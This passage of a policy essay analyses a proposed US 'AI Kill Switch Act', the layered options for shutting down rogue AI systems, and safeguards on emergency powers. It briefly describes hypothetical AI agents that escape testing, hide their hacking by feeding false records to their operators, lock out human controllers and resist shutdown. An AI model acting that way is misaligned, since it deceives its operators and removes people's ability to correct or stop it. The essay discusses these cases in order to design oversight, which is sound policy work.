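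Both gaps look fixable. Congress could keep the exclusion for tests but end it when a model gets out of the test environment. For misuse, it could add a trigger set at a defined level of danger. It would also need to restrict the use of export controls against AI models, because the bill would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the one in June.

### Systems that an order can't reach

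Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that different incidents need different kill switches. A company can stop a criminal from using its hosted model by closing an account, but stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed might require several organisations to act together. Officials would need to know the source of the incident, the least disruptive way to stop it, and whom to call.

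*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), arranges the possible responses in six steps. The first three are monitoring, disabling the agent's passwords and accounts, and having the developer shut down the model. If the shutdown fails, the remaining steps are closing the data centre, cutting its network connections, and finally cutting its electricity. The AI Kill Switch Act stops at the third step because its orders go to the company that offers the model.

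The white paper describes a hypothetical mid-sized company that licenses a powerful model, modifies it for hacking and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, including hospitals, and feeds the company false records to hide this. The model's original developer has no control over the modified version. Lieu's bill would cover the company only if it earned $500 million a year from the system, so Homeland Security might have nobody it could order to act.

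Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut power to an AI system quickly. Officials would first have to find the right building, and its backup generators might keep the computers running, as happened at data centres in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues also argue that policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out that decision.

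No company can switch off a copy of a model that someone else has downloaded. Lieu acknowledged in August that the bill as written doesn't cover these open-weight models, and argued that closed models were the ones already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). This is a good reason to start with closed models, but it weakens as open ones catch up. A switch for closed models would mainly allow time to strengthen other defenses, such as the security of hospitals and power grids.

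### The switch as a danger in itself

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article by lawyers and technologists, argues that a kill switch would create new risks for critical infrastructure without solving the problem it is meant for. If thousands of hospitals depend on a model, anyone who can turn it off can harm all of them at once. A hostile government might find it easier to steal the switch than to attack the hospitals one by one.

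The ability to shut down AI models is dangerous, but most of that danger already exists. Anthropic switched off two models within hours in June, so it evidently had the ability without a law. Under Lieu's bill, officials would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so officials couldn't switch off a model themselves. The new weakness is that somebody could forge an order. The department could make forgery much harder by agreeing beforehand on a secure channel and a way to verify orders.

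The article begins with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its human controllers. This is a better objection, because software controls could fail when people need them most. It supports adding physical switches, which some participants in RAND's exercises also suggested, and testing whether the controls work when the system resists.

A legitimate shutdown can also do harm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* raises the question of how businesses that depend on a model would keep operating. Under the bill, Homeland Security would have to consider backup systems, earlier versions of the model and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but customers wouldn't have to have a backup. Hospitals that can work for a week without AI would be safer in a shutdown or an ordinary technical failure, so a backup might well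 be worthwhile for them even if a shutdown never happens.

### When emergency powers outlast the emergency

Many people in Washington suspected that the June order was political. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) thinks an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor. This doesn't prove that officials acted in bad faith, since Amazon's report was real, but without a public standard or written reasons, they couldn't easily show that they had acted in good faith.

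American history gives good reason to worry about emergency powers. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the framers of the Constitution probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

In the 1970s, a Senate committee found that national emergencies declared as long ago as 1933 were still in force. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents routinely renew emergencies, and every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the one Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Donald Trump did in 2019 when Congress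 tried to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

A *sunset clause* makes a law or an order expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. The 1976 Act shows that this achieves little if the person who holds the power can also renew it. Sunsets seem to work better when legislators have to vote on renewal. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators wide powers to collect business records, with an expiry date, and renewed them several times. Leaks then revealed how the government was using these powers. When they came up for renewal again in 2015, Congress banned the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It let the powers lapse in 2020.

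*Judicial review* lets a court cancel an unlawful order, but often too late to prevent the damage. The Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, about a year after the first of them took effect. Legion LegalTech sued 11 days after the June order, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A short automatic time limit on such orders would probably help a company that loses its main product more than the right to appeal would.

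*Graduated orders* give officials milder options than a complete shutdown. As an invented example, suppose officials receive a warning about a model that, if real, would mean $10 billion of damage. Shutting down the model would prevent all of the damage but cost its users $2 billion. Suspending the suspicious accounts would prevent 80% of the damage and cost $100 million. If a shutdown were the only option, it would be worth ordering when the chance that the warning was real exceeded 20%. Suspending the accounts would be worthwhile above 1.25%, and a shutdown would be better only above 95%. But if the system could move between accounts, a suspension might prevent only 20% of the damage, and a shutdown would be better above about 24%. Officials therefore need both options, and some idea of whether the incident can be contained by suspending accounts.

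Rasser proposes a new law that would use all three safeguards. An independent agency would have 72 hours to check a claim about an acute threat. It could then order temporary measures, ranging from requiring a patch to restricting access, but would have to publish written findings within 30 days.

| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No published standard | A covered incident | A credible, acute threat |
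| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary | Independent agency |
| Milder options | None offered in the order | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons | Not published | Report to Congress, no deadline | Written findings within 30 days |
| Time limit | None announced | None | Order lapses if the agency misses a deadline |
| Court review | Under general law | Appeals court, if the company files within 60 days | Yes |

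Rasser's plan would also require a 30-day review before every release, because the agency could realistically check a claim in 72 hours only if it already knew the model. The review would burden developers whether or not an emergency happened. The agency would also need far more people and money, since the Commerce Department's existing centre for testing AI has only about 30 staff. Congress could adopt the time limits and written findings without the review, but the first emergency order would then be based on weaker evidence.

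An order with a time limit could expire during a real loss of control, while the system was still a threat. The law could therefore allow renewals but require the government to present new evidence to a judge each time. That evidence shouldn't be hard to find if a model really had resisted being shut down.
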